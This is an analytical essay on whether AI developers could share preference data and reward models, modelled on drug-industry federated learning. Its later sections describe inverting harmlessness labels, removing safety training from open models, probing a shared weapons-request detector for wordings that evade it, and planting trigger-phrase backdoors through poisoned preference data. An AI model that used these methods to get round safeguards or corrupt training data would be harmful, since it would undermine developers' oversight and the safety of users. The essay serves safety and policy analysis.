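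Members can still attack the total and may learn that somebody in the group used a molecule, but not who. If one company leaves, the others can compare the totals before and after to estimate what it contributed, so Oldenhof and colleagues suggest letting companies join or leave only in groups. Secure aggregation gives two members no protection from each other, since A can subtract its own 0.30 from the total and recover B's update. The weak protection in small groups is a problem for AI developers because so few of them train the most capable models, and in a pool of three, each member can narrow the source of a contribution to two others.

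Adding random noise to the updates would have mathematically guaranteed privacy, but it would have reduced the accuracy of MELLODDY's models too much. Secrecy also made the models harder to test. A model's score is inflated if one company tests it on molecules that closely resemble those another company trained on. But *Splitting chemical structure data sets for federated privacy-preserving machine learning* explains that even knowing which molecules resemble a competitor's is sensitive, so the companies couldn't fully compare their molecules.

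### MELLODDY's small gains

MELLODDY had European public funding, and its members included Novartis, Bayer and AstraZeneca. They trained models on more than 2.6 billion data points, covering over 21 million molecules and 40,000 assays (Heyndrickx, Mervin and colleagues, 2023, *MELLODDY*). An assay is a laboratory test of what a molecule does, such as whether it blocks a certain protein. The companies had collected the results over decades and treated them as trade secrets because patents did not yet protect most of them.

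MELLODDY split its model in two rather than merge the companies' results, because two companies that study the same protein usually follow different laboratory procedures. All ten companies trained a common trunk, which converts a molecule's structure into a general description. Each company also trained a private head, which uses that description to predict the results of its own assays. The companies removed the assay names before training, so even the platform held only numbered columns.

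Oldenhof and colleagues compared the joint model with the model each company could train alone, using

gain = (joint score − own score) / (perfect score − own score)

Chen and colleagues used the same kind of measure for their ten alignment failures. If a company's own model scored 0.50 out of 1, a 4% gain would mean a joint score of 0.52.

| Metric | What it measures | Typical gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
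| Area under the precision–recall curve | How many of the molecules the model picks as active really are, averaged from strict to loose cut-offs | 4% |
| R² | How much of the variation in measured values the model explains | 2% |
| Conformal efficiency | How often the model can commit to one answer at a fixed error rate, a sign of how well it copes with new kinds of molecules | 10% |

All ten companies gained something. Heyndrickx and colleagues found that more data kept helping, but with diminishing returns. The gains were markedly larger for tests of safety and of how the body absorbs and breaks down a drug. Outside laboratories sell standard sets of safety tests, so safety results are probably more alike across companies than other results are. Companies also compete less over such results than over which molecules work. MELLODDY therefore seems to have helped most with the research that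 best fits the definition of precompetitive.

For each assay, a company could choose whichever model performed best on separate data, so it could use its own model where the joint one did worse. Computing was fairly cheap, at $1.19 million in the final year, or about $119,000 per company, but coordination was harder. An outside firm audited the platform, at least three companies had to review every later change to the code, and one company's mistake could mean extra work for all the others.

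### Why large contributors gained least

Andrew Buchanan, a former AstraZeneca scientist, complained to Amsen that MELLODDY could be unfair because companies that contributed a lot of data gained little, while those that contributed less gained more. We would expect this when extra data bring diminishing returns, because the others' data add little to what a company with a large collection has already learned. The formula that Aouad and colleagues derived for reward models implies the same.

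Giving large contributors more influence over the model doesn't solve the problem. MELLODDY's standard weighting counted every data point equally, so companies with more data already had more influence. The project also tried making the companies' influence more equal, but the joint model did worse.

Payment could make the exchange fairer. Suppose a reward model trained on A's data alone is worth $8 million to A, one trained on B's data alone is worth $3 million to B, and a joint model is worth $9 million to each. A gains $1 million from joining and B gains $6 million. The Shapley value, a standard way of dividing joint gains, gives each member the average of what it adds across every possible order of joining. If A joins first, it adds $8 million. If it joins second, it raises the total from $3 million to $18 million, adding $15 million. The average is $11.5 million. The joint model already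 gives A $9 million of that, so B should pay A the remaining $2.5 million, which leaves each of them $3.5 million better off than alone.

With ten companies, calculating exactly what each is owed for its contribution would mean training a model for each of the 1,023 combinations of members. Even an estimate is difficult, because secure aggregation, which persuades companies to join by protecting their privacy, also hides what each one contributed. Oldenhof and colleagues describe private ways of scoring contributions as largely unexplored.

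### A joint protein model

The Federated OpenFold3 Initiative reported much larger improvements in 2026. AbbVie, Astex, Bristol Myers Squibb, Johnson & Johnson and Takeda further trained OpenFold3, the open model from AlQuraishi's laboratory, on private structures of proteins with small molecules attached. Apheris runs the platform. The company is based in Berlin, according to Science News' *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions*.

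Apheris puts the number of private structures at 20,167. The Protein Data Bank has about 10,600 structures that contain an approved or experimental drug, so the companies roughly tripled the relevant data. They tested the model on another 1,056 private structures, chosen from projects unlikely to appear in the other companies' training data.

The test used two measures. The pose of a ligand, the small molecule, is correct if the model places it within 0.2 nanometres of its measured position. An interface, where the ligand and protein touch, counts as high quality if its local accuracy score is at least 0.8 out of 1. DeepTech also reports results for Boltz-2, the strongest public model in the comparison.

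| Model | Correct ligand poses | High-quality interfaces |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenFold3 before joint training | 28.9% | 35.6% |
| Boltz-2 | 36.5% | 40.9% |
| Joint model | 46.8% | 52.1% |

The team trained another copy of OpenFold3 on the Protein Data Bank up to November 2025, without the private structures, to test whether newer public data explained the improvement. This copy did clearly worse than the joint model. The joint model also improved at predicting how proteins fit together, although nobody had trained it to do this. On 443 complexes of several proteins, it predicted 62.6% of the interfaces between proteins correctly, compared with about 40% for a public model.

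On MELLODDY's scale, the joint model in Apheris' *AI Structural Biology (AISB) Network* closed about 25% of the distance to a perfect score on both main measures. But this figure compares the joint model with a public model, while MELLODDY compared its joint model with what each company could do using its own data. An improvement over a public model shows that private data are valuable, which a company could also discover by training on its own structures. The gain from working together is the joint model's lead over the best model that one company trained alone. *AI Structural Biology (AISB) Network* reports that the joint model beat every single-company model, but the headline figures don't show by how much.

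These results come from the company that sells the platform, and outsiders can't repeat the test because it used private structures. DeepTech, relaying *Nature*'s September 14, 2026 coverage, notes that the team had not tested the model on public benchmarks or compared it with the newest systems. Gabriele Corso, who heads the company behind Boltz, found the result plausible because his team had also seen clear improvements after training on drug companies' private data.

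The team also attacked the finished model and found no usable leak. An attacker would already need a molecule's full three-dimensional structure to confirm that a company had trained on it, and would then learn very little.

### Ten weeks and eighty processors

The initiative took less than ten weeks from the first joint training run to the finished model. Apheris' *A new operational standard for industrial federation* describes how each company trained on 16 graphics processors inside its own systems. The companies combined their updates, each about two gigabytes, after each round of ten training steps. No round could finish until the slowest company had sent its update. A delay of 24 seconds in each round adds up to 40 minutes over 100 rounds, so each company had to pass security and computing checks before taking part.

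DeepTech reports that getting the data into the same form was the hardest part. The companies stored structures in different formats, with different names and notes, so they agreed on a standard, and each converted and checked its own files. AI developers would have to do the same with prompts, ties and strength-of-preference ratings before their reward models could learn from one another's data.

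The participating companies own the model's weights. According to a *Nature* passage quoted in Human Progress' *drug firms are building their own version of alphafold*, there were no plans to offer the model outside the group. These ownership terms let the companies keep the joint model to themselves, although Amsen had written in April 2026 that the work would improve the public tool for everyone. Public money still paid for much of what the model is built on, including the archive on which OpenFold3 was first trained. Four companies, including AstraZeneca, have since started a second project to predict how tightly a molecule binds, even though AstraZeneca scientist Engkvist has suggested that generating public data might work better.

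### Exchanging finished models

Companies can also share what they have learned from their data without training a model together. In a European project called eTRANSAFE, drug companies shared more than 10,000 studies of drug safety. *A Simple Framework for Collaborative Development of Predictive Models* (Rodríguez-Belenguer, Amberg and colleagues, 2025) describes how four of the project's members, BASF, Merck Healthcare, Novartis and Sanofi, then looked for a way to learn from molecules too secret to share.

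Each company trained a simple model to predict the results of the Ames test, which uses bacteria to check whether a chemical causes mutations. It then exported the model as a small text file of coefficients and averages, which its staff could read before sending, even by email. The companies combined the four models in several ways. One rule classified a molecule as dangerous if any model did, and another required at least three matching predictions. The combined models did slightly better than the best single model and much better than the worst.

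The results depend heavily on how many models must flag a molecule before the group does. Suppose each of four models catches 80% of dangerous molecules and wrongly flags 20% of safe ones, and their errors are independent. If one warning is enough, the group catches 99.8% of the dangerous molecules but flags 59% of the safe ones. If at least three warnings are required, it catches 82% and flags only 3%. AI developers could combine their models for detecting weapons requests in the same way. Each developer could choose its own rule, so they would not need to agree on how cautious an assistant should be.

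The four companies also needed a test set that none of them had trained on. They started with 10,264 molecules from published research. Each company ran a program on its own computers to flag any molecule that matched its training data, and a university collected the results. Removing the flagged molecules left 2,442. The check revealed nothing about secret molecules because all the molecules tested were already public. AI developers could clean a public test the same way, with each reporting which questions appear in its training data. They would have to trust one another to report honestly, and a company whose model had memorized the answers might not want to disclose that.

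Eli Lilly launched TuneLab in September 2025. Small biotech companies that qualify get free use of 18 of Lilly's models, which were trained on data that DeepTech values at $1 billion. In return, they let Lilly train the models on their data by federated learning. More than 600 companies applied, and by April 2026 Lilly had accepted about 50 after interviews about their needs and the rigour of their science.

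Lilly's arrangement largely avoids the complaint about MELLODDY. Lilly expects to give more than it gets from any one user, but it chooses the users and keeps control of the models. A large AI developer could similarly lend a reward model to university groups in exchange for the right to train on their labels. The groups would get a model they couldn't afford to build, although the developer could end the arrangement at any time.

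### How far the comparison holds

Drug companies can settle many disagreements about their data by repeating an experiment. AI developers can settle some disagreements about code or arithmetic by checking the result, but no experiment can show that a brisk answer is better than a warm one.

| | Drug discovery | Alignment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Useful life of the data | Often decades | For many labels, until the model changes |
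| Time from a better joint model to a product | Usually more than ten years | Weeks or months |
| Protection for the finished product | Patents | No close equivalent |
| Check on the joint model's errors | Laboratory tests and clinical trials | Evaluations, which may share the errors |

MELLODDY suggests how developers could train together even where there are no right answers. They could train a common trunk to recognize features such as invented references, buggy code or flattery, while each used a private head to weigh these features according to its own instructions. Two companies that disagree about borderline questions on toxins could then keep their opposite preferences without publishing their instructions. They could also share a head for clear refusals, as MELLODDY's platform allowed companies to do for standard assays.

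This design has a problem that the drug companies didn't face. The reward models share a trunk and so have the same base model, but each developer's policy has its own. In Malik and colleagues' experiments, a mismatch between the reward model's base and the policy's harmed reinforcement learning but not best-of-N sampling, so a joint reward model might be useful only for lighter work such as flagging doubtful labels.

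Drug chemists also have a better defence against a model's mistakes. When they pick the highest-scoring molecules from a list of millions, they pick some that the model has overrated, just as best-of-N sampling picks some overrated answers, but they then make and test the molecules. During reinforcement learning, a policy can exploit a reward model's errors for thousands of steps before anyone checks its answers.

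A drug company can spend months preparing old measurements because they will still be accurate when it finishes. Preference data go out of date sooner, so AI developers would have to run a joint project almost continuously. Apheris expects later rounds to need less preparation, but every member would still have to wait for the slowest one.

Drug companies can share a prediction model more easily because each can patent the medicines it discovers. An AI developer has no such protection if a rival uses a joint reward model to release a better assistant a few months later. But patents didn't cover most of the data in MELLODDY either. The companies kept that data secret, as AI developers do with their labels, and federated learning let them train together without revealing it. The lack of patents is therefore a stronger objection to sharing models that improve a product than to sharing models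 that detect requests for help with weapons, because detection models win few customers.

BioCentury's *Federated learning tests its limits in drug discovery* (2026) explains that federated learning helps when useful data are scattered across companies, but not when the whole industry has done too few experiments, as with studies of how well drugs work in patients. Singhera, Overhulse and colleagues (2026), in *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, instead see combining existing data as the main difficulty. They point out that a cancer's "stage" can mean different things in two registries because one system allows staff to enter missing information as a negative finding.

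Alignment has both problems. Developers hold millions of preference comparisons, but "better" can mean different things in them. They have far fewer expert judgements about which research will work, and perhaps very few examples of rare, serious failures. Federated learning could help with the comparisons, though AI feedback is already a cheap substitute for them in many cases. Developers would first have to pay people to produce the scarcer data.

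An experiment with reward models could show whether joint training is worth the effort. Each company would train one policy with a reward model built from its own labels and another with a joint reward model. New labellers would then compare the two policies' answers, following that company's instructions. Measuring only how well the reward models predict labels would miss the problem that Malik and colleagues found. Comparing the joint model with a public one would overstate the benefit of federation, because some of the improvement would come from the company's own data.

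## How shared feedback could be misused

Federated learning keeps each company's labels private, but every member gets a model that scores answers. If the score measures harmlessness, anyone who has the model can also use it to find harmful answers.

### Reversing a harmlessness score

Someone could reverse a reward model's ranking of answers by swapping the chosen and rejected answers in every pair it is trained on. The Bradley–Terry formula then gives −r instead of r, and the rest of the training stays the same. Suppose a model refuses a dangerous request half the time, and 80% of labellers prefer the refusal. With a penalty strength of 0.5, training on their labels raises the refusal rate to 94%, while training on the swapped labels lowers it to 6%.

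In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), crowdworkers marked the more harmful reply, and their choices were reversed to produce HH-RLHF's harmlessness labels, which favor the safer reply. *Safer-Instruct* (2023), which presents an automatic way to generate safety comparisons, acknowledges that people could invert its labels to train a harmful model. It calls this "not a particularly new risk", since any data made of matched opposites can be inverted in the same way. Used as intended, about 4,500 of Safer-Instruct's comparisons, mixed with as many about helpfulness, raised a small model's share of safe answers from about 50% to 94% on prompts from two other datasets.

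Drug designers have shown how little work it can take to reverse what a model is rewarded for. The organizers of a Swiss conference on chemical and biological weapons asked Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, to speak about the misuse of AI in drug discovery. The company's software invents molecules and normally penalizes those it predicts to be toxic. For the talk, its researchers rewarded predicted toxicity instead. In under six hours, the software produced 40,000 candidates, including the nerve agent VX and new molecules predicted to be even more toxic. *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery* (2022), by chief executive Sean Ekins, Fabio Urbina and two colleagues, describes the experiment.

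Nobody made or tested the molecules, so *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of AI drug design, concludes that the experiment showed how easily someone can redirect such software, but not that the new molecules are toxic. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biodefence at George Mason University, told Scientific American that past weapons programmes often failed at things that had seemed possible in theory (*AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*). The cancer researcher Elana Fertig thought that generating so many candidates so quickly could still speed up a weapons programme.

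Most preference data would be less useful to a weapons maker than the toxicity score. That score came from data on what chemicals do to animals, so reversing it pointed the software towards real toxicity. A crowdworker's label records only whether an answer looked harmful. A crowdworker with no training in chemistry can tell that an answer describes how to make a poison, but not whether the method would work. Reversing such labels makes a model more willing to answer dangerous questions without making its answers more accurate. Reversing an expert's labels could also make the answers more accurate.

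### What a bad actor already has

Making an open model willing to help with harmful requests costs little. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, review several studies of how easily people can remove safety training from open models. One team did this to a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for less than $200 of computing, and another used only about 100 examples. Even at $10 each, 100 examples would cost $1,000, so a free set of refusal comparisons would save a bad actor little. Many people don't need to do this themselves because, according to *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), others have already modified numerous open models to disable their safeguards.

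Open models are also nearly as capable as private ones. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts the gap at only several months. If the best private model refuses a request, the user can wait for an open model of similar ability and remove its safety training.

Developers may come to protect open models by filtering dangerous subjects out of the pretraining data. This seems to prevent misuse more reliably than teaching a model to refuse, because the model never learns the material. Training such a model on reversed refusal labels would achieve little, but training it on a published collection of correct hazardous answers would teach it what the developer had filtered out. Such a collection would therefore become more dangerous as other safeguards improved.

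| Material | What a bad actor would gain | Risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Preferences about tone | A ruder or duller assistant | Very low |
| Ordinary refusals | Examples of compliance, which are already easy to get | Low |
| Records of attempts to elicit harm | Approaches that worked on a real model | Moderate, falling as developers fix the faults |
| Expert-labelled hazardous answers | Dangerous text, and an expert's opinion of which version is right | High, and lasting |

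Anthropic had to decide whether to publish the third kind in 2022, after paying crowdworkers to provoke its models into bad behaviour. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) list the arguments on both sides in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*. The records could help others build safety classifiers and study how attacks work, and few groups could afford to collect their own. Anthropic had paid the crowdworkers at least $60,000, and engineering and computing raised the total cost at least tenfold. But people could also use the records to train harmful models or find weaknesses in systems already in use. Anthropic published the records, calling the dataset a public good.

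It was reasonable to publish records of what ordinary people could get out of the models of 2022. A similar collection from 2026 could include long conversations in which skilled attackers got an agent to break into a computer network. Publishing it could do real damage if other companies' agents had the same weakness.

Removing the answers from the fourth kind of material may not make it safe, because a rubric for marking a hazardous answer may list everything a correct answer has to contain. For the other kinds, sharing the standard is a good alternative to sharing the verdicts.

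Sharing a model that detects weapons requests can also help people evade it. Anyone with a copy can test different wordings in private until one gets through, and that wording will then work against every company that relies on the same detector. Companies could reduce this risk by combining a shared detector with one they don't share.

### One dishonest contributor

A contributor can also harm other members of a pool by adding misleading labels, which may cause the same fault in every model trained on the pool. The contributor could be a company, a data vendor or a single contractor, and the motive could be as ordinary as advertising.

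In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) tested how much damage altered preference labels can do. They changed 3% of the comparisons in HH-RLHF to teach models to mention a certain name, such as Tesla or Starbucks, whenever a prompt contained a particular phrase. They trained 22 open models on the altered data and compared each with a copy trained on clean data. When prompts lacked the phrase, most models behaved almost normally, so an ordinary test would have missed the fault.

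With the phrase, mentions rose by less than one percentage point in one model and by 82 points in another, averaged over four names. Larger models were not reliably safer. In the Llama 2 family, the rise was 67 points for the 7-billion-parameter model and 12 points for the 13-billion-parameter model. In Qwen 2.5, it was 31 points at 7 billion and 78 points at 14 billion. Nobody can yet predict which models are vulnerable, so a company can't assume its own is safe because another member's was.

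Effects were weaker in other experiments. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), 10% of the comparisons favoured answers with a negative view of AI. Two models learned to prefer those answers in nearly all the training pairs, but only some of their answers to new prompts expressed the view.

A larger pool is safer if an attacker needs to contaminate a certain share of the data, but not if a certain number of records is enough. Fu and colleagues found that the effect grew with the contaminated share, but their datasets had a fixed size, so the share and the number rose together. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) separated the two and concluded that the number matters, in both pretraining and fine-tuning. Anthropic, which worked on the paper with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, reports that 250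 documents were enough to make models produce gibberish in response to a trigger, while 100 were not. This held for models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

Those experiments planted a low-stakes fault and did not use preference data, so the figure of 250 may not apply to a pool. If it did, corrupted data would be much harder to find. Suppose ten companies contribute 100,000 comparisons each. If an attacker needs 3% of the pool, one dishonest member has to corrupt 30,000 comparisons, or 30% of its own contribution. An auditor who reads ten of that member's records at random has a 97% chance of finding a corrupted one. If 250 corrupted comparisons are enough, the auditor has to read about 1,200 records for a 95% chance. Even after reading a corrupted record, the auditor may not recognize it, because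 a misleading label can look like an ordinary disagreement about which answer is better.

Provenance records help the pool's operators deal with a fault once somebody finds it. If every comparison comes with its contributor, labeller, instructions and the name of the model that wrote the answers, the operators can withdraw everything from a suspect source. They can also train a series of reward models, each leaving out a different contributor's data, which takes ten extra models for ten contributors. If an odd behaviour disappears only when one company's data are missing, those data are the likely cause. This method doesn't help with faults that nobody has noticed, and a fault that appears only in response to a particular trigger can stay hidden for a long time.

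Automated filters can miss deliberately contaminated data. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) describes attempts to give models a favourable view of a person, country or religion through ordinary-looking training examples. The contamination could survive defences that filtered or rewrote the data. The researchers tested fine-tuning on example answers rather than preference pairs, but preference pairs may not be any easier to clean. People also don't often check preference data by hand. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024) examined HH-RLHF more than two years after its release, and the researchers believed this was the first external audit of any preference dataset.

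Anthropic argues that defenders have one advantage, because attackers must commit to their bad examples before defenders decide how to look for them. A pool could use this by holding new contributions for a few weeks while members inspect them. But preference data become less useful as models change, so the delay would make the contributions less valuable.

Federated learning makes these defences harder to use. With secure aggregation, the coordinator can't find out whose update was bad. A federated pool would have to rely more on testing the finished model and on contracts that let an auditor inspect a member's data if something goes wrong.

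Training with verifiable rewards avoids much of the problem. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out that this kind of training uses no outside preference labels that someone could corrupt. Members who want to work together on maths or code could therefore share prompts and checking programs, which each member can read and run, instead of verdicts they have to take on trust.

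### Whether better feedback speeds up AI in general

Some people who worry about advanced AI object to sharing feedback even if nobody misuses it. Preference training makes models more useful, which earns developers money to build more powerful ones. A shared pool might therefore hasten the dangers its founders want to reduce.

InstructGPT makes the first step of this argument hard to deny. Bai and colleagues also found that training for helpfulness and harmlessness improved larger models' results on standard language tasks, although it made small models' results worse. People still dispute how much this speeds up AI overall.

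Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF at OpenAI, defended the work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He thought that developers could have got most of the commercial benefit by training on good example answers, and that somebody would have developed RLHF soon anyway. Holding it back might also have led people to underestimate AI for longer, with faster and more abrupt progress once they realized their mistake. The benefit, in his view, was that researchers got a basic method on which to build and test more ambitious ones.

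Oliver Habryka replied that ChatGPT had brought perhaps $10 billion of extra investment into AI, and that most of its success was due to RLHF. Christiano gave more credit to the chat format and its ease of use. Their estimates were closer than they first appeared. Habryka put total investment in AI in 2023 at $200–500 billion, so $10 billion would be an increase of 2–5%. Christiano guessed that this might bring human-level AI forward by one or two weeks, and that releasing ChatGPT had brought it forward by one to four weeks in total. Habryka thought the extra money would speed up AI three to five times as much as other investment in the field, because more of it would go directly towards building such systems.

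Another reader argued that if RLHF was coming anyway, alignment researchers had gained nothing by developing it. Christiano answered that doing things sooner matters. This is a fair reply, but it applies to the drawbacks as well as the benefits, since developing RLHF sooner also meant selling better products sooner.

That argument was about the effect of inventing and popularizing a method, which a shared pool of preference data can't repeat in 2026. The leading developers already use preference training, and cheap AI feedback supplies many of the comparisons they need. Extra comparisons help newcomers most, so sharing ordinary ones would help weaker developers catch up more than it would advance the best models. People who fear a race between many companies will see this as a drawback, but it may appeal to those who worry that a few companies will control AI.

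The objection is still strong for feedback that improves skills companies sell. Expert coding comparisons are the clearest case, and they already fail the test for precompetitive research. Records of how researchers judge proposals are among the most promising things to share, but they are a harder case because a model that learned to recognize promising alignment experiments would probably also get better at spotting ways to make AI more capable. A pool could start with judgements about whether a proposal addresses a real safety problem, which should carry over to capabilities work less than judgements about whether an experiment is well designed.

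Tests for deception and labels for clear refusals of weapons requests are the least likely to speed up capabilities, because they do little to make a model better at paid work. For the same reason, they are the easiest to justify sharing on commercial grounds.

### Who should get what

Most of these risks depend on who receives the material, so developers have more choices than publishing it or keeping it secret. Toh and Jain propose three tiers of access to AI models, with stricter conditions for models that are more capable and could do more harm. They want public bodies, not developers, to decide which tier a model belongs in. A pool of feedback and tests could use four levels: open to the public, open to vetted researchers, open to members only, and never released.

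Ordinary refusals and definitions of terms are suitable for public release. Release is permanent, because nobody can recall every copy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) makes this point about model weights, and it applies equally to data.

Vetted researchers could receive recent records of attempts to elicit harm, once the affected developers have had time to respond. Developers already limit access to some models in this way. In September 2026, OpenAI said it would at first reserve the strongest cybersecurity abilities of its Astra model for trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). *Safer-Instruct* describes a plan to ask users to sign a data-use agreement. Such an agreement may deter misuse, but it can't retrieve a copy once someone has passed it on.

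Hosting a reward model gives its owner more control, because researchers send answers to the host's computers and receive only the scores. Ekins recommends similar controls for drug-design software, along with a waiting list. A user could still look for the answers with the lowest scores, but the host can limit the number of requests, record them and cut off anyone who seems to be doing this.

Detectors and hidden tests are better shared only with members. Even in a small group, employees and contractors at each company may leak the material. A small membership also shuts out university groups, who have the most to gain from sharing. A pool could admit some of them under the same security rules as the companies.

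Expert-labelled hazardous answers, and rubrics that reveal what a correct answer contains, should stay with the organization that made them. That organization can still help rivals by running its private test on their models and telling them the results, much as OpenAI and Anthropic did with their internal tests in 2025.

The same two companies have since shown how rivals can announce a dangerous finding together without revealing how to reproduce it. In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at both companies, testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government first and consulted it about what to publish. Their statement leaves out the methods and the exact dates of discovery, and they have restricted access to the findings.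 They do explain that the weaknesses are not an immediate threat, that the newer post-quantum standards don't share them, and that everyone should move to those standards faster, which is what most people need to know in order to act.

Anthropic had been much more open in July, when its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two earlier attacks in detail because neither affected any system in use. A pool could apply the same rule to new ways of getting around safety training, and publish the details only when no widely used model is still vulnerable.

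Withholding the details made the December findings harder for outsiders to judge. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that a week of conflicting warnings unsettled markets before the companies and the government issued statements to calm people. A trusted outside body that had seen the evidence could have helped outsiders judge the findings, and a shared pool would need such a body for its own restricted findings.

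Cryptography is also an unusually easy case, because people can protect themselves by switching to an existing standard, without knowing how the attack works. An AI developer that learns its model sometimes helps with a weapons request usually needs to see examples to fix the fault. Rivals would therefore need a private way to send such examples to the developer, and an agreement about what to tell the public.

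## Trade secrets, contracts and competition law

AI developers that privately share dangerous examples with rivals also reveal how their models fail. Companies normally keep this information secret, and some have promised vendors or customers that they will. The fourth premise of the argument for pooling is that the drawbacks of sharing, including the commercial ones, are bearable. Whether this is true depends first on how much a competitor could learn from the material.

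### What the data give away

Recent preference data show what a company is working on. If a third of last month's prompts ask for changes to spreadsheets, a competitor can guess that the company is preparing a spreadsheet product. A rival's sales staff could use the rejected answers as a list of the model's mistakes. Many of the answers also come from an unreleased model, because developers want on-policy data. A competitor who read them would know how good the model was before its release.

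Labeller instructions reveal more in fewer pages. They can cover when an assistant should disagree with its user, how many warnings a medical answer should include, and many similar judgements that together give a model its character. A competitor could copy those judgements without repeating the trial and error behind them.

Some instructions have leaked. In June 2025, Business Insider found that the data vendor Scale AI kept customers' project documents in Google Docs that anyone with the link could open. Manuals that Google had marked confidential described the problems Google saw in its chatbot Bard, including trouble with complex questions, and how contractors should fix them. The leak probably did Google little commercial harm because it had replaced Bard with Gemini more than a year earlier, but the manuals would have been far more useful to a competitor while Google was still working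 on Bard.

American law protects information as a trade secret only while its secrecy gives it value and its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Publication permanently ends that protection. A members-only pool with confidentiality agreements can preserve it, but the agreements cannot stop engineers from remembering a rival's instructions.

Much of the sensitivity comes from knowing whose data they are. A record of a model helping with a weapons request embarrasses its developer only if the developer can be identified. A pool could remove the names, much as the Structural Genomics Consortium hides which company nominated a protein. Members would still need to trace corrupted labels, so the operator would have to keep the names and reveal them only when something went wrong. Even without names, an expert who reads enough answers may recognise the model by its style.

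### Meta's stake in Scale AI

Developers had trusted outside vendors with this material for years. In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, which labelled data for several leading developers, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead Meta's AI work. Within days, Reuters reported that Google, Scale's largest customer, planned to leave. Google had expected to pay Scale about $200 million that year. OpenAI confirmed that it was also ending its work with Scale, but said it had begun doing so months earlier.

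Meta's shares in Scale carried no voting rights, and Scale promised to stay independent and protect its customers' data, but this did not reassure Google. Scale cut about 14% of its staff the following month, and its new chief executive blamed the cuts on the company having grown too fast.

Google may also have had other reasons to leave, such as price or quality, and OpenAI began leaving too early for the Meta deal to fully explain its departure. Still, the timing suggests that developers can accept a supplier that sees every customer's instructions, unless a competitor owns half of it. Confidentiality promises did not make up for the change of ownership. A pool run by one of its largest members would have the same problem.

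### Contracts and terms of service

A company that is willing to share data may not have the right to. Lambert warns that vendors' default terms often prohibit open release, sometimes in the fine print. Vendors have a reason to insist on this, since they can sell similar comparisons to several customers only if none of them gives the data away. But default terms are negotiable. NVIDIA, for example, published the HelpSteer data it had paid for. A pool that commissions new labels can buy the right to publish them at the start, whereas a developer with years of old contracts would have to renegotiate with each vendor.

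A developer that buys AI feedback from a rival may not be free to train on it, let alone share it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all forbid customers to use their models' outputs to develop competing models, and a judgement that GPT or Claude makes about two answers is one of those outputs.

It is less clear what binds someone who downloads a dataset someone else made with one of these models, because terms of service are a contract with the customer who accepted them. UltraFeedback, which contains GPT-4's ratings, has a licence that permits almost any use, and Hugging Face trained Zephyr on it. A large company with more to lose in court may be more careful. One cautious solution is PRISM's split licence, which bars commercial use of the models' text but not of the human text.

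Members of a pool could solve this by permitting one another to train on their models' answers. Meta went further in 2024 by changing its Llama licence to let developers train other models on Llama 3.1's answers if they put "Llama" in the new model's name. Judging with an open model whose licence allows such training would avoid the problem.

### Users' conversations

Some of the most useful prompts come from customers, who gave them to one company. Under the European Union's data protection law, a company needs a legal basis for using personal data and can't freely reuse the data for a purpose incompatible with the original one. A person who lets OpenAI train on a conversation has not agreed to share it with Anthropic. If that person later has the data erased, OpenAI must normally tell everyone it gave the data to, which is impossible if thousands of strangers have downloaded the dataset.

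Removing names from data is often not enough to keep people anonymous. In 2006 the internet company AOL published about 20 million searches by more than 650,000 people, with a number in place of each name. New York Times reporters soon identified one of them, a woman in Georgia, from her searches. Conversations with an AI assistant are longer and often more personal than searches.

Prompts written for research avoid most of these privacy problems. Contributors to HH-RLHF and PRISM, for example, knew they were producing research data. But such prompts are less realistic than real requests, so developers that rely on them may miss problems that appear only in ordinary use. Datasets that record labellers' politics or nationality, as PRISM does, can also identify the labellers. Privacy problems are greatest for old customer data and hardly affect tests, so they are a much better reason to create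 new data for sharing than to refuse to share anything.

### Rivals that share information to protect secrets

In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began sharing information to stop others copying their models through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Developers often distill their own models to make smaller ones, but the three companies accuse Chinese developers of distilling theirs on a large scale through disguised accounts. Anthropic has named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. DeepSeek maintains that its innovations are original. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google exchange data on suspected copying through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit whose members also include Amazon, Meta and Microsoft.

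Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, an August 2026 article on the legal obstacles, lists information that companies could usefully exchange, including signs that accounts are connected, the accounts' traffic sources and behavior, and hashed prompts. A hash is a short code computed from a text. Two companies can compare hashes to find out whether they received the same prompt without showing each other their other prompts. AI developers could use the same method to check whether a hidden test question has turned up in a rival's training data, but only if the wording is identical, because changing one letter changes the hash.

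This cooperation has been limited. Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, testified that because of competition law, members had been cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation and had not discussed how to counter it. So companies seem to have exchanged evidence of copying without agreeing on a joint response.

The companies also have unusually strong incentives to cooperate against copiers. A copier that OpenAI shuts out can turn to Claude or Gemini, so each company is safer when its rivals catch copiers too. The companies also share information about suspicious customers rather than about their own plans. Sharing recent preference data would reveal those plans and would not bring the same mutual protection, so their willingness to cooperate against copiers is weak evidence that they would pool feedback.

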